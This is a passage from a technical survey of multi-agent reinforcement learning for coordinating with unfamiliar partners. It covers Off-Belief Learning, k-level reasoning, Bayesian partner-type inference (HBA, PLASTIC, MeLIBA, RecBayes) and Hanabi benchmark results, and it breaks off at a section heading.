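Treutlein and colleagues address this problem by training many Other-Play policies and keeping the one that an agreed function ranks highest. They prove that the result is optimal for players who share a learning algorithm but no names for the actions. They also criticize this solution, because the ranking function can be arbitrary, such as a neural network with random weights, and zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary agreements. They propose letting developers share only high-level ideas for an algorithm, not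 seeds, parameters or code, but admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. They suspect that SAD with Other-Play scores more than eight points lower in cross-play than in self-play because of the objective itself rather than imperfect training.

A more practical drawback is that the developer must know the symmetries beforehand. They are obvious in Hanabi, but finding them in a general team task is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which is to decide whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from the names of the points.

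### Off-Belief Learning

A year after Other-Play, Hu and colleagues proposed Off-Belief Learning (OBL), which needs no symmetries and acts directly on the agent's beliefs. In self-play, the meaning of a hint depends on the policy the agents are learning, and that policy depends on what the hint means, so an accidental association between a hint and a card can reinforce itself until it becomes a convention. OBL breaks this loop with two policies. The agent interprets all past actions as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had taken them, and it plans as if everyone will follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on.

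Let $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i)$ be the belief that agent $i$ would hold if everyone had followed $\pi_0$ so far. The value of an action is then

$$Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i) = \sum_{\tau} \mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau^i)\Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{\tau'} P(\tau' \mid \tau, a)\, V^{\pi_1}(\tau') \Big],$$

where $s$ is the current state in the record $\tau$, $\tau'$ is the record one step later, and $V^{\pi_1}(\tau')$ is the expected future reward when all agents follow $\pi_1$ from there. The new policy favours the actions with the highest values:

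$$\pi_1(a \mid \tau^i) = \frac{\exp\big(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i)/\kappa\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a' \mid \tau^i)/\kappa\big)}.$$

The temperature $\kappa$ sets how much randomness remains. As it approaches zero, the agent simply takes the best action.

The usual choice for $\pi_0$ is a player who acts at random. Its actions don't depend on what it sees, so its policy cancels out of Bayes' rule and leaves the grounded belief. Any other $\pi_0$ that ignores private observations gives the same result. Hu and colleagues call the resulting policy an optimal grounded policy, because it is the best way to play for agents that take every action at face value and know that their partners do the same.

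In Hanabi the cancellation is almost exact. *The Convention Gap* (2026) describes past actions at this level as carrying "almost no information" beyond their literal content. One reason they carry any is that players can't name a colour or rank their partner doesn't hold. The number of legal moves, and therefore the probability of any particular random move, depends on the partner's hand.

### A cat, a dog and a light bulb

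Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a small game. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She can signal with a light bulb, end the game for a reward of 1, or take a penalty of 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet too. Bob can then guess the animal, gaining 10 if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess for a reward of 0.5.

Self-play agents use the light as a code and earn 10. In half of the runs they learn that "on" means cat, and in the other half that it means dog, so agents from separate runs earn 10 when their codes match and lose 10 when they don't.

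With a random $\pi_0$, Bob learns nothing from the light. He gives each animal a probability of 0.5, so a guess is worth 0 on average and he takes the reward of 0.5 for not guessing. Alice anticipates this, so she expects 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game, and $10 - 5 = 5$ from removing the barrier, which lets Bob see the pet and guess correctly. She removes it, and agents from separate runs earn 5 together.

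Alice gives something up to communicate here, but she does so through a fact that Bob can see for himself. By the same reasoning, a grounded Hanabi player gives useful hints. It expects its partner to act sensibly on their literal content, but it infers nothing from its partner's choice of hints.

### Why separate runs reach the same policy

Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given $\pi_0$ and a positive temperature, there is exactly one $\pi_1$. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. On the last turn, $\pi_0$ fixes the belief, and the belief alone determines the value of each action and so how the last player acts. The values on the turn before depend only on that turn's belief, which $\pi_0$ also fixes, and on the last player's behaviour, which is now known, and so on back to the first move. This argument fails for ordinary self-play, because the belief on the last turn depends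 on how the learned policy plays the earlier turns. Since independent learners all arrive at the same $\pi_1$, their cross-play score equals their self-play score, at least when they compute $\pi_1$ exactly.

The argument applies only when players move one at a time, so a game with simultaneous moves has to be rewritten with one player moving first and the other moving without seeing that choice. In the three-action game, the second player then assumes that the first chose at random. The first two actions are worth an average of $(2 - 2 + 1)/3 \approx 0.33$ each and the third is worth 1, so the second player picks the third action and the team earns 1 whatever the first player does. OBL selects this safe action without using the fact that the first two actions are symmetric.

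A second theorem shows that $\pi_1$ scores at least as well as $\pi_0$, apart from a small loss due to the temperature. If a team follows $\pi_0$ until the last turn and then switches to $\pi_1$, all earlier moves came from $\pi_0$, so the belief is correct, and choosing the best action under a correct belief can't lower the score. Switching one turn earlier can't lower the score either, because the earlier moves still come from $\pi_0$ and the later ones from $\pi_1$, exactly as the calculation assumes. Repeating this step back to the first turn replaces $\pi_0$ completely.

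The loss comes from the remaining randomness in $\pi_1$. Hu and colleagues bound it by $\kappa/e$ per turn, about $0.37\kappa$, but this is too low when there are more than two actions. If one of 20 actions is better than the rest by $2.5\kappa$, the expected loss is about $1.5\kappa$. A standard bound of $\kappa \ln |A|$ for $|A|$ actions is correct and also vanishes as the temperature approaches zero, so the conclusion still holds.

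### Adding conventions one level at a time

An agent that never interprets its partner's moves plays Hanabi much worse than it could. OBL can bring interpretation back in a controlled way by using the policy learned in one round as the $\pi_0$ of the next. Starting from a random $\pi_0$ gives the grounded level-1 policy. A level-2 agent interprets its partner as a level-1 player, who shares useful facts and avoids bad moves. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the level-2 agent infers that the partner can see a reason against it. Level 3 interprets its partner as a level-2 player, and so on. Hu and colleagues show that if this process reaches a policy that no longer changes, no player can gain more than a small amount by departing from it.

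In Hanabi, the first conventions come from the order in which level-1 players give hints. When a level-1 player wants its partner to play a card, it names either the colour or the rank first, depending on which is more likely to leave the partner with a card known to be playable. The order therefore carries information about the card, which level-2 players use and later levels build on.

OBL resembles an older account of how people reason about one another, the Rational Speech Acts model of language. In that model, a literal listener takes words at face value, a speaker chooses words that will help the literal listener, and a more sophisticated listener works out why the speaker chose them. A level-1 OBL agent listens like the literal listener and speaks like the speaker, while a level-2 agent listens like the more sophisticated listener. The Rational Speech Acts model mostly covers simple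 communication tasks, whereas OBL applies the idea to long games in which agents act as well as communicate.

Cognitive hierarchies, from behavioural economics, also start with a random player and add levels, but they assume that the partner's future moves come from lower levels too. In the game with the pet, a level-1 Alice expects Bob to choose at random among his three options even after he has seen the animal. Removing the barrier then has an expected reward of about −4.8, so she ends the game for a reward of 1. At higher levels, the agents in Hu and colleagues' experiment adopted incompatible light codes and never tried the barrier. Even in a game without hidden information, a cognitive hierarchy may need as many levels as the game has turns to reach the best policy, while OBL finds it at level 1.

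### Training on imagined hands

The backward calculation is feasible only for tiny games. For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues combined Q-learning with a belief network of the kind used in Learned Belief Search, and trained that network on games played by $\pi_0$.

A training step has two strands. The agent chooses an action in the real game, which continues as usual. The program also draws a hand for the agent from the belief network and sets up an imagined game with that hand in place of the real one. It applies the same action there, lets the partner reply with the current version of $\pi_1$, and adds up the rewards and the estimated value of the agent's next position. The network learns from this total:

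$$G'_t = r'_t + r'_{t+1} + \max_a Q(a \mid \tau'_{t+2}),$$

where the primes mark what happened in the imagined game. Hu and colleagues call these steps fictitious transitions.

Suppose the partner has a habit of naming "red" when the agent's newest card is playable. In the real games, that card would usually be playable after the hint, and ordinary Q-learning would reward playing it. In the imagined games, the card is playable only as often as the literal facts imply, so the habit brings no extra reward and is not reinforced.

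The explicit belief has to shape the training targets to have this effect. Hu and colleagues point out that an ordinary Q-learning agent given the grounded belief only as an input would still develop conventions. For example, SAD's input includes BAD's V0 belief, but SAD agents from separate runs still can't play together.

### Scores by level

Hu and colleagues trained five runs of each level and tested them with several partners. One was Clone Bot, an imitation agent trained to predict human moves in 240,954 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena. It averages 21.01 when playing with itself. Two others were learned agents, each with a strong habit. The rank agent, trained with Other-Play, hints at ranks to get its partner to play cards. The colour agent does the same with colours, because it received extra reward for colour hints early in training. A game scores zero if the players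 lose their third life.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With rank agent | With colour agent | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| OBL level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| OBL level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| OBL level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
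| OBL level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents averaged 20.92 in Hanabi with almost no conventions. An ordinary value-decomposition agent, trained with the same software, averaged 24.27, so conventions add roughly 3.4 points to a two-player team's score. The true gain may be somewhat smaller, since the trained networks only approximate the best grounded policy. Level 4 agents score only 0.17 points below the ordinary agent, and they still play well with partners from other training runs.

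Level-1 agents' play matches the theory fairly well. They knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. For another 28%, they knew only the rank, but Hu and colleagues found that these cards were safe to play whatever their colour. The agents also gave so many hints that they often ran short of tokens. Late in the game, they sometimes played one or two unknown cards in case they fit, but stopped when they had one life left.

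With Clone Bot, even the level-1 agent scored 13.56, compared with 8.55 for Other-Play. Level 2 added 2.5 points, and levels 3 and 4 together added only 0.7. From level 2 to level 4, the average score rose by three points with the colour agent but fell by about 1.5 with the rank agent. Other-Play's high score with the rank agent is weak evidence of how well it plays with unfamiliar partners, because the rank agent is one of the five Other-Play runs.

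In three-player cross-play, where each team combines agents from three separate runs, OBL level 4 averaged 23.02 and Other-Play averaged 17.36. The advantage was smaller with Clone Bot, where the best OBL level scored 14.09 and Other-Play scored 12.18. In *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans*, a summary for Meta's research site, Hu, Wu and Foerster add that many Hanabi players found OBL agents more intuitive to play with than earlier agents, but they give no figures there.

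### K-level reasoning as a rival account

K-level reasoning is a simple form of cognitive hierarchy in which each level learns the best response to the level directly below it, without computing beliefs about the partner. For the Other-Play paper, Hu and colleagues had tried both k-level reasoning and a hierarchy in which each level learns to play with all the lower ones, and neither worked. Scores in the k-level chain rose and fell from one level to the next. Level 9 averaged 10.26 in self-play and 6.87 in cross-play, while level 10 averaged 6.54 and 2.05. The other hierarchy had reached only 7.22 and 2.04 after five levels and several days of training.

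Hu and colleagues thought this unsurprising in hindsight. They describe a game in which two players must choose the same lever out of ten. Nine levers pay 1 and the other pays 0.9. Strangers can agree only on the lever that pays 0.9. But a level-1 agent plays with a random partner, so each of the other nine levers is slightly better for it, and all nine are equally good. It picks one of them arbitrarily, and every higher level copies that choice.

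Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, got much better results by changing the training schedule. They first trained five levels one after another, for 24 hours each. The level-5 agent scored an average of 22.77 with the level-4 agent from its own run, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. It lost all three lives in 0.4% of games with its own partner and in about 20% with the others. In more than 90% of these failures, the network had given the fatal play a positive value and the safe alternatives negative ones. Each level had adapted so closely to one fixed partner that it misjudged positions that arose with others.

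Cui and colleagues then trained all five levels at once for 24 hours, with each level regularly fetching the latest version of the one below. This almost removed the problem. Level 5 averaged 23.47 with its own level-4 partner and 23.16 with those from other runs. They also trained one more agent alongside the others to play well with all the levels, mostly the top two, and called the combination SyKLRBR.

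| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With rank agent | With colour agent | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-level, one level after another | 16.97 | 17.17 | 12.36 | 14.80 | 13.03 |
| K-level, all levels at once | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.90 | 17.21 | 15.86 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, all levels at once | 21.65 | 21.42 | 15.12 | 14.13 | 14.59 |
| SyKLRBR | 23.40 | 23.29 | 17.01 | 17.62 | 16.59 |

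According to Cui and colleagues, every level acts almost at random early in training, and its policy keeps changing afterwards. The level above therefore learns with a partner whose actions have no stable meaning beyond their literal content, so it has to rely more on grounded information. To check this, they trained one belief network on games by the final level-1 policy and another on games by ten versions saved during training. The cross entropy was 1.58 for the first and 1.70 for the second, so a mixture of old and new partners reveals less about the hidden cards. Random exploration was a problem for SAD because it made the meaning of actions less clear. In the k-level chain, a similar ambiguity keeps agents from relying too much on arbitrary meanings, without any explicit model of beliefs.

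SyKLRBR scores slightly lower than OBL level 4 in cross-play (23.29 against 23.76) and much lower with the colour agent, but higher with the rank agent. Cui and colleagues also report that it scores slightly higher with Clone Bot (16.59 against 16.00). The Off-Belief Learning paper, however, gives 16.76 for OBL with Clone Bot, although the two papers report identical Clone Bot scores for Other-Play and for k-level agents trained one level after another. Which method does better with Clone Bot therefore depends on which OBL figure is used, and the two are probably about equal.

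### What Off-Belief Learning costs

Cui and colleagues object that OBL needs a simulator to generate its fictitious transitions. The simulator must be able to place the game in any chosen state, with an invented hand in place of the real one, and continue from there. This is easy for a card game, but an agent that learns from recorded or real-world interaction can't set up states this way. K-level training uses only games that the agents actually play.

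OBL also takes a lot of compute, because every level needs a new belief network and a new policy. Forkel and colleagues wrote their own version and trained it to level 6 with two players. It reached 24.30 in cross-play, but a single run took more than 240 hours on one graphics card. A plain recurrent network took more than 40 hours, and it later did slightly better when trained with a high entropy coefficient.

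The belief network is also a weak point. It learns from games played by $\pi_0$, but during training it has to interpret games played by $\pi_1$, which reach very different positions. The mismatch is greatest at level 1, since random players seldom get far into a game. In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues call this covariate shift and propose two fixes. One weights the belief network's training games approximately by how often a different policy would produce them. The other weights the policy's own errors in a similar way, emphasizing situations that come up in cross-play. Forkel and colleagues list the second method's level-5 agents at 24.30, compared with 23.76 for the original level 4.

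Errors can also build up from one level to the next. In the game with the pet, OBL runs agreed at level 1 but began to diverge at higher levels. Some situations occur so rarely that the learned beliefs about them are mostly noise, and each new level amplifies the noise. Hu and colleagues suggest raising the temperature to counter this.

Muglich and colleagues object more broadly that OBL keeps agents from learning a large class of behaviours, and they question whether strangers really have to avoid such conventions to cooperate. Hu and colleagues concede that people do some things their method cannot reproduce. Human players discard predictably, so that a partner can rely on their discards despite uncertain beliefs. People also get used to each other and establish new conventions in the middle of a game. An OBL agent assumes the same $\pi_0$ throughout the game, so it will still misread a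 partner's unusual colour hints after seeing ten of them.

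## 2021 to 2026: inferring the partner's policy during play

An agent trained with Off-Belief Learning cannot adapt to its partner's habits during a game. It could adapt if it treated the partner's policy as another hidden variable and updated its belief about that policy after every move.

To learn to infer a partner's policy, an agent needs experience with varied partners, which also helps agents that infer nothing. Suppose that the three-action game now lasts ten rounds with the same partner, and that half of the training partners always choose the first action and half always choose the second. An agent without memory learns to choose the safe third action every time and earns 10. An agent with memory can choose the third action once, see what its partner does and match it for the other nine rounds, earning 1 + 9 × 2 = 19. Training with varied partners is enough to teach caution, but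 the extra nine points require inference. A recurrent network might learn that inference from the reward alone, so a fair test of an explicit posterior must compare agents trained with the same partners.

### A list of partner types

In 1967 and 1968, John Harsanyi showed how to analyse games in which players lack information about one another. He gave each player a type, drawn at random from a distribution that everyone knows. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy adapted this idea in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015) for an agent that has to work with strangers. Their method, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), treats each type as a complete policy. The agent doesn't know which types exist, so its user supplies a list of them.

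If $P(k)$ is the prior probability of type $k$, and $H^s$ is the history of play before step $s$, the agent's belief after $t$ steps is

$$P(k \mid H^t) = \eta\, P(k) \prod_{s=0}^{t-1} \pi_k(a^j_s \mid H^s),$$

where $\eta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each action that the partner takes multiplies a type's probability by the chance that this type would have taken it.

The prompter and the saver from the red-card example show how quickly this works. The prompter gives the colour hint for a 1 with probability 0.8, and the saver does so with probability 0.1. If the player starts with even odds, one colour hint on a card that proves to be a 1 raises the probability that the partner is a prompter to 0.89, as before, and a second raises it to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.01), or 0.985. The last column below shows how informative the next hint is for a new card that has a 0.3 chance of being a 1 before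 the hint.

| Hints so far on cards that proved to be 1s | Probability that the partner is a prompter | Probability that the next hinted card is a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.75 |
| Many | close to 1 | 0.77 |

After two hints, the player knows almost as much as it would about a familiar partner. The prior matters most at the start. If the player had started with a probability of only 0.1 that its partner was a prompter, that probability would be 0.47 after one hint and 0.88 after two.

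HBA then chooses the action that does best on average over the types. For a real or imagined history $H$, the value of its own action $a^i$ is

$$E(a^i \mid H) = \sum_k P(k \mid H^t) \sum_{a^j} \pi_k(a^j \mid H)\, Q(a^i, a^j \mid H),$$

where $Q$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the agent's best action on the next turn. That value depends on the turn after it, and so on without end. In practice, programs stop after a fixed number of turns.

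With several partners, the agent keeps a posterior for each one and multiplies them together. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) notes that most of this literature assumes the partners' types are independent. The assumption is doubtful for a group of friends, who probably share conventions.

### Partners missing from the list

*An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (2019) assumes that the partner's true type is always on the list of candidate types. *E-HBA* (2019) allows that the partner may follow none of them. When that happens, the posterior does not show it, because it only compares the types with one another and its probabilities always add up to 1.

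Suppose the real partner gives the colour hint for half of the 1s it sees. Each hint multiplies the odds of a prompter by 8, and each 1 the partner does not hint divides them by 4.5. After ten of each, the odds are about 315 to 1, so the player is more than 99% sure that it has a prompter. It now expects a hint for 80% of 1s, when the real rate is 50%, so it treats every missing hint as stronger evidence than it is.

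Deterministic types cause a worse problem. If a type gives an action probability 0 and the partner takes that action, the type's probability falls to 0 and stays there, even if the type predicted every other move correctly. If this happens to every type, the posterior is undefined.

Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *Making Friends on the Fly*, deal with this by lowering a teammate type's probability less when it predicts an action wrongly. Their method, PLASTIC, learns types from earlier teammates instead of relying only on hand-written ones. One version trains a classifier on each past teammate's behaviour to predict its next action, then plans by using these predictions to simulate the game. The other learns a separate policy for playing with each past team and chooses among those policies. This second version needs no simulations, so it can handle more complex games. Barrett and Stone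 applied it to simulated robot soccer in *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains*.

Both versions update the weight $w_k$ of a past teammate's model or policy by a gentler rule than Bayes':

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k \big(1 - \eta\,(1 - P(a \mid k))\big), \qquad \eta \leq 0.5.$$

Here $\eta$ is a fixed setting that limits how much weight a model can lose in one update. A model that gave the observed action probability 0 loses at most half of its weight. In the red-card example with $\eta = 0.5$, one hint raises the probability of the prompter from 0.5 to 0.62, and a second raises it to 0.73. It takes nine hints under this rule to reach the level of certainty that Bayes' rule gives after two.

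Barrett and colleagues write that this rule is guaranteed to converge to the true model if the list contains it. The guarantee is reasonable for a deterministic partner but can fail for a random one. Suppose the partner chooses one action 70% of the time and another 30%. With $\eta = 0.5$, the correct model keeps about 78% of its weight per turn, while a wrong model that always predicts the more common action keeps about 81%, so the wrong model eventually has more weight. Exact Bayesian updating would favor the correct model. The evidence that the gentler rule works better in practice is also thin, since it comes from tests Barrett and colleagues describe as informal.

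Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a game where predators chase prey, and with seven in simulated soccer. Six of the soccer teams had finished in the top eight of the 2013 RoboCup simulation league, and none had been written to work with unfamiliar teammates. They measured how much an agent knows about its teammates' next moves on a scale from 0, for guessing at random, to 1, for perfect prediction. An agent that knows only that its teammate comes from one of the seven teams scores 0.425 in the smaller version of the soccer task and 0.295 in the full version. Although independent developers had created the teammates, the new ones were similar enough to the old ones for PLASTIC to adapt quickly.

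### Partners who look alike or change

A player cannot distinguish some types of partner just by watching them. Suppose two kinds of prompter give the same hints, but one plays its newest card after a hint of "blue" and the other discards it. If the player never hints "blue", the posterior probability of each type stays at 0.5. This doesn't matter if the player would treat both types the same way. Otherwise, the player may have to hint "blue" about an unimportant card to find out which type it has.

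HBA has no reason to run such a test. In *E-HBA*'s formula, the types respond to the imagined history $H$, but their probabilities stay fixed at $P(k \mid H^t)$, the belief at the moment of planning. The agent therefore cannot foresee that an action now would teach it something useful later. A Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected reward while still learning about its partner, takes such learning into account.

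Because the belief stays fixed, HBA averages over all the types again at each imagined step, so the imagined partner can act like a prompter on one turn and a saver on the next. Barrett and colleagues avoid this by choosing one model at the start of each simulation and keeping it to the end. They point out that the simulation can otherwise reach positions that none of the models predicts.

A partner may also really change its habits. After ten hints on 1s, the odds that the partner is a prompter rather than a saver are $8^{10}$ to 1, more than a billion to one. If the partner then switches to the saver's habits, it has to pass over fourteen 1s before the player considers a saver more likely. Because each observation multiplies the odds, the posterior settles on a type quickly but is slow to shift when the partner changes.

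One alternative, mentioned in *Robust Stochastic Bayesian Games for Behavior Space Coverage* (2020), is to add up each type's probabilities for the observed actions instead of multiplying them. This keeps the odds between types from growing without limit. The prompter type has probability 0.89 after one hint on a 1 and still has 0.89 after a hundred such hints. The player would detect the switch after 11 passed-over cards, only a little sooner than with multiplication, and would never have become confident of the partner's type in the meantime.

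### MeLIBA: a learned posterior

A written list of partner types works for a few types in a small game, but it is harder to write one for partners who vary continuously or whose behaviour depends on a long history. In *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021) instead train a network to do the inference, using a method called MeLIBA. In each training game, the agent plays with a partner drawn from a fixed population, so it can learn how to adapt within a single game.

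MeLIBA describes a partner by two sets of numbers. The character $m$ stays fixed, and the mental state $m_t$ can change at every step, for example to count how often others have cooperated. An encoder network reads the history and produces a mean and a variance for each number. These define the approximate posterior, $q_t$. A second network, the decoder, has to predict the partner's future actions from $m$ and $m_t$. Training the two networks maximises

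$$\mathbb{E}_{q_t}\big[\log p(\text{partner's future actions} \mid m, m_t)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1}).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalizes the difference between the new posterior and the previous one, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, so the posterior changes only when the evidence justifies it. The policy receives the means and variances as inputs and learns by PPO. The variances let it account for its remaining uncertainty about its partner. The policy's reward does not train the encoder.

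The agent sees the whole state and its partner's actions, so it has to infer only the partner's policy.

Zintgraf and colleagues first tested MeLIBA on 13 rounds of the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Each earns 1 if both swerve and loses 1 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets nothing and the other gets 8. The partner is one of three programs, which swerve after the agent has swerved once, twice or three times in a row, respectively. The three behave identically until the agent starts to swerve, so the agent has to give up possible gains at first to find out which one it faces. It can then swerve just often enough to make the partner swerve, and drive straight when the partner does, earning 8 every second, third or fourth round.

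MeLIBA learned this strategy using only one number for the character and one for the mental state. The first number distinguished the three programs within a couple of rounds, and the second came to track the number of swerves. A version without the mental state did worse. However, a plain recurrent policy trained only on the reward also found the best strategy quickly, so an explicit posterior was unnecessary in this game.

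In the second test, two players collected coloured coins on a 10 × 10 grid and took them to banks of the same colour. The partner was one of three hand-written programs. Two collected only one colour each, and the third alternated between colours. The agent did best by collecting the coins that its partner would leave. Average returns over three training runs were:

| Agent | Average return |
|---|---|
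| MeLIBA | 10.1 |
| MeLIBA without the mental state | 10.0 |
| Policy that sees one random sample from a learned posterior | 10.2 |
| Recurrent policy trained on reward alone | 7.7 |
| Policy that cannot adapt | 1.3 |

All five agents met the same partners, so partner diversity does not explain the differences between them. The 2.4-point gap between MeLIBA and the recurrent policy supports the claim that training on reward alone produces poor internal beliefs. A simple classifier could identify the partner's type accurately from MeLIBA's posterior, but less reliably from the recurrent network's hidden state.

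The three agents that learned to predict the partner scored about the same, though, and it made no difference whether the policy received the whole posterior or a single sample from it. In this game the benefit came from learning to predict the partner's actions, and tracking the remaining uncertainty added nothing measurable. The test partners came from the same three programs as the training partners, so the result does not show how MeLIBA would play with other kinds of partners.

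### One belief network for many partners

Muglich and colleagues tested a similar approach in Hanabi with unfamiliar partners. They trained one belief network on games by several separately trained teams and used it to predict the hidden cards, without trying to identify the partner.

Such a network still has to infer the partner's conventions. If each training game comes from one of several known policies, the most accurate possible prediction of the hidden cards is

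$$P(\tau \mid \tau^i) = \sum_k P(k \mid \tau^i)\, P(\tau \mid \tau^i, k).$$

The resulting belief averages the beliefs under each partner policy, weighted by the probability of that policy given the play so far. Training pushes the network towards this average without anyone having to list the partner types. For partners outside the training set, there is no such guarantee, and the network relies on their habits resembling those it was trained on.

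The network is a transformer, the kind of architecture used in language models. It takes the player's history and predicts the hand one card at a time, as in Learned Belief Search. Muglich and colleagues trained some networks on games played by one policy and others on games played by six or 12, then tested them on games played by a policy absent from their training data. The networks trained on several policies predicted the cards almost as well as a network trained on the test policy.

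Muglich and colleagues also examined what the agents' conventions convey. For SAD agents, a network's accuracy on an unseen partner was more closely linked to how well that partner played with one of the training partners when the network predicted only whether a card was playable, discardable or neither. They conclude that SAD conventions mostly convey what to do with a card, while Other-Play conventions also convey its exact identity.

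To use the belief in play, they trained a new agent as a best response to a group of six of the 13 SAD agents, meaning it learned to play well with all six. One version received the belief network's hidden state as an extra input, and the other did not. They tested both versions with the seven remaining SAD agents. They repeated the experiment with the 12 Other-Play agents, training with six and testing with the other six. Some tests added search on the agent's own turns, with hands sampled from a belief network trained on either one partner or six.

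| Test partners | Agent | No search | Search, belief from one partner | Search, belief from six partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | Best response | 10.29 | 11.32 | 12.01 |
| SAD | Best response with belief input | 12.36 | 12.03 | 12.47 |
| Other-Play | Best response | 17.49 | 17.81 | 18.31 |
| Other-Play | Best response with belief input | 18.30 | 17.99 | 18.41 |

SAD agents average 6.26 in cross-play without varied training partners or the belief input. Training with six partners raises the score by about four points, to 10.29, and the belief input adds about two more. Varied partners therefore account for about two thirds of the improvement. This share is approximate because the 6.26 covers all 13 agents, while the other scores cover only the seven test agents. For Other-Play agents, which start at 16.88, varied partners add 0.6 points and the belief adds 0.8.

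The standard errors are about one point. Muglich and colleagues' permutation tests give strong evidence that the belief has an effect with SAD partners (p < 0.0001), but weaker evidence with Other-Play partners (p ≈ 0.06).

Training on diverse partners also improves the belief network. When the best response has no belief input and plays with SAD partners, search adds about one point if the belief network learned from one partner and 1.7 if it learned from six. When the agent already has the belief input, search adds almost nothing, probably in part because the simulated partner is picked at random from the six training partners, regardless of how the real partner has been playing. The simulated moves therefore don't reflect the evidence about the partner's conventions, although the sampled hands do.

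A belief trained on SAD agents also helped with Other-Play agents, whose conventions are quite different. It raised the best response's score from 17.49 to 18.11, and to 18.99 with search. The best score with unfamiliar SAD agents is still 12.47, about half of what those agents score with copies of themselves.

### Recognising a team without seeing its actions

*RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) studies whether an agent can work out which team it has joined and what task the team is doing when it can't see its teammates' actions or even their locations. A robot joining a team in a building may face this problem, whereas Hanabi players see every action.

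An earlier method by some of the same researchers did this with exact Bayesian updates. For each known combination of team and task, it used a model of how the world changes when that team is at work. The agent compared its own observations with each model's predictions, so it didn't need to see its teammates' actions. Human experts had to write the models as tables, the largest of which had about 4,800 states.

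RecBayes replaces the tables with a recurrent classifier. The agent first trains a separate policy for each known combination and records its own actions and observations. The classifier learns to name the combination from these records, and its output serves as the posterior. During play, the agent mixes its policies in proportion to their probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid h_t) = \sum_k P(k \mid h_t)\, \pi_k(a \mid h_t),$$

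where $h_t$ is the agent's own history so far. Mixing policies like this is not the same as choosing the best action under uncertainty. In the three-action game with two equally likely partners, the policy trained for one partner chooses the first action and the policy trained for the other chooses the second. The mixture earns 0 on average, and the safe third action, which neither policy ever chooses, would earn 1. The shortcut works well only if the classifier becomes confident before much is at stake.

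Ribeiro and colleagues tested RecBayes in two grid games, one about collecting food and one about catching prey, with up to about 970,000 states. The agent sees only the 5 × 5 area around itself. It replaces one member of a team that uses one of three strategies, and sometimes it must also work out which side each member should approach a target from. The classifier eventually identified every team and task.

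To score the results, Ribeiro and colleagues set the original teammate's speed at 1 and a random agent's speed at 0, and count anything above 0.90 as near-optimal. RecBayes reaches this in 10 of 12 settings with one learning algorithm and 11 of 12 with another. The scale is generous, however, because random agents take hundreds of steps. On the larger grids, the number of steps needed to finish a game shows more:

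| Setting on the 10 × 10 grid | Original teammate | Agent told the team and task | RecBayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, identify the task | 9.3 | 21.5–33.7 | 33.9–66.5 |
| Food, identify the team | 11.5 | 15.2–15.7 | 19.3–25.9 |
| Prey, identify the task | 12.1 | 16.3–17.5 | 59.4–78.7 |
| Prey, identify the team | 42.2 | 20.2–31.8 | 18.8–32.7 |

The ranges cover the two learning algorithms. When the agent only has to recognise the team, it is often almost as fast as an agent that already knows the team. Recognising the task can take several times longer, even when the score counts as nearly optimal. In the food game, for instance, taking 33.9 steps, compared with the teammate's 9.3, gives a score of 0.94.

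The RecBayes tests include an agent that is told the team and task, which shows how much performance is lost to uncertainty about them. They don't include a single recurrent network trained on all the teams that learns to adapt without a classifier. Comparing RecBayes with such a network would show whether the explicit posterior is useful. RecBayes also assumes that the agent has encountered the current team before, so it avoids the problem of a missing type.

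Other recent systems predict teammates in ways that are only loosely Bayesian. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Think How Your Teammates Think*, borrow from active inference, a theory of how brains perceive and act. Each agent reconstructs its own observation from a teammate's position, estimates the teammate's belief as a set of numbers, and predicts its action. It ignores teammates whose viewpoint it cannot reconstruct well. All the agents train together, so none has to infer an unfamiliar teammate's policy. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Before We Act*, present CARE, a method for robots that handle objects together. In training, CARE compares what happens when teammates react to a robot's action with what happens when they repeat the movements they would have made anyway. A network learns to predict this difference, the value of the teammates' response, from the robot's own history.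 The robot departs from its usual action only if the predicted benefit exceeds a safety margin. CARE averaged 85.8% success on six simulated tasks, against 72.5% for the next best method, and 35% against 22.5% on four harder ones. These figures compare complete systems, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from predicting responses. CARE doesn't address unfamiliar teammates either, because its robots all run the same policy.

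### A posterior beside a language model

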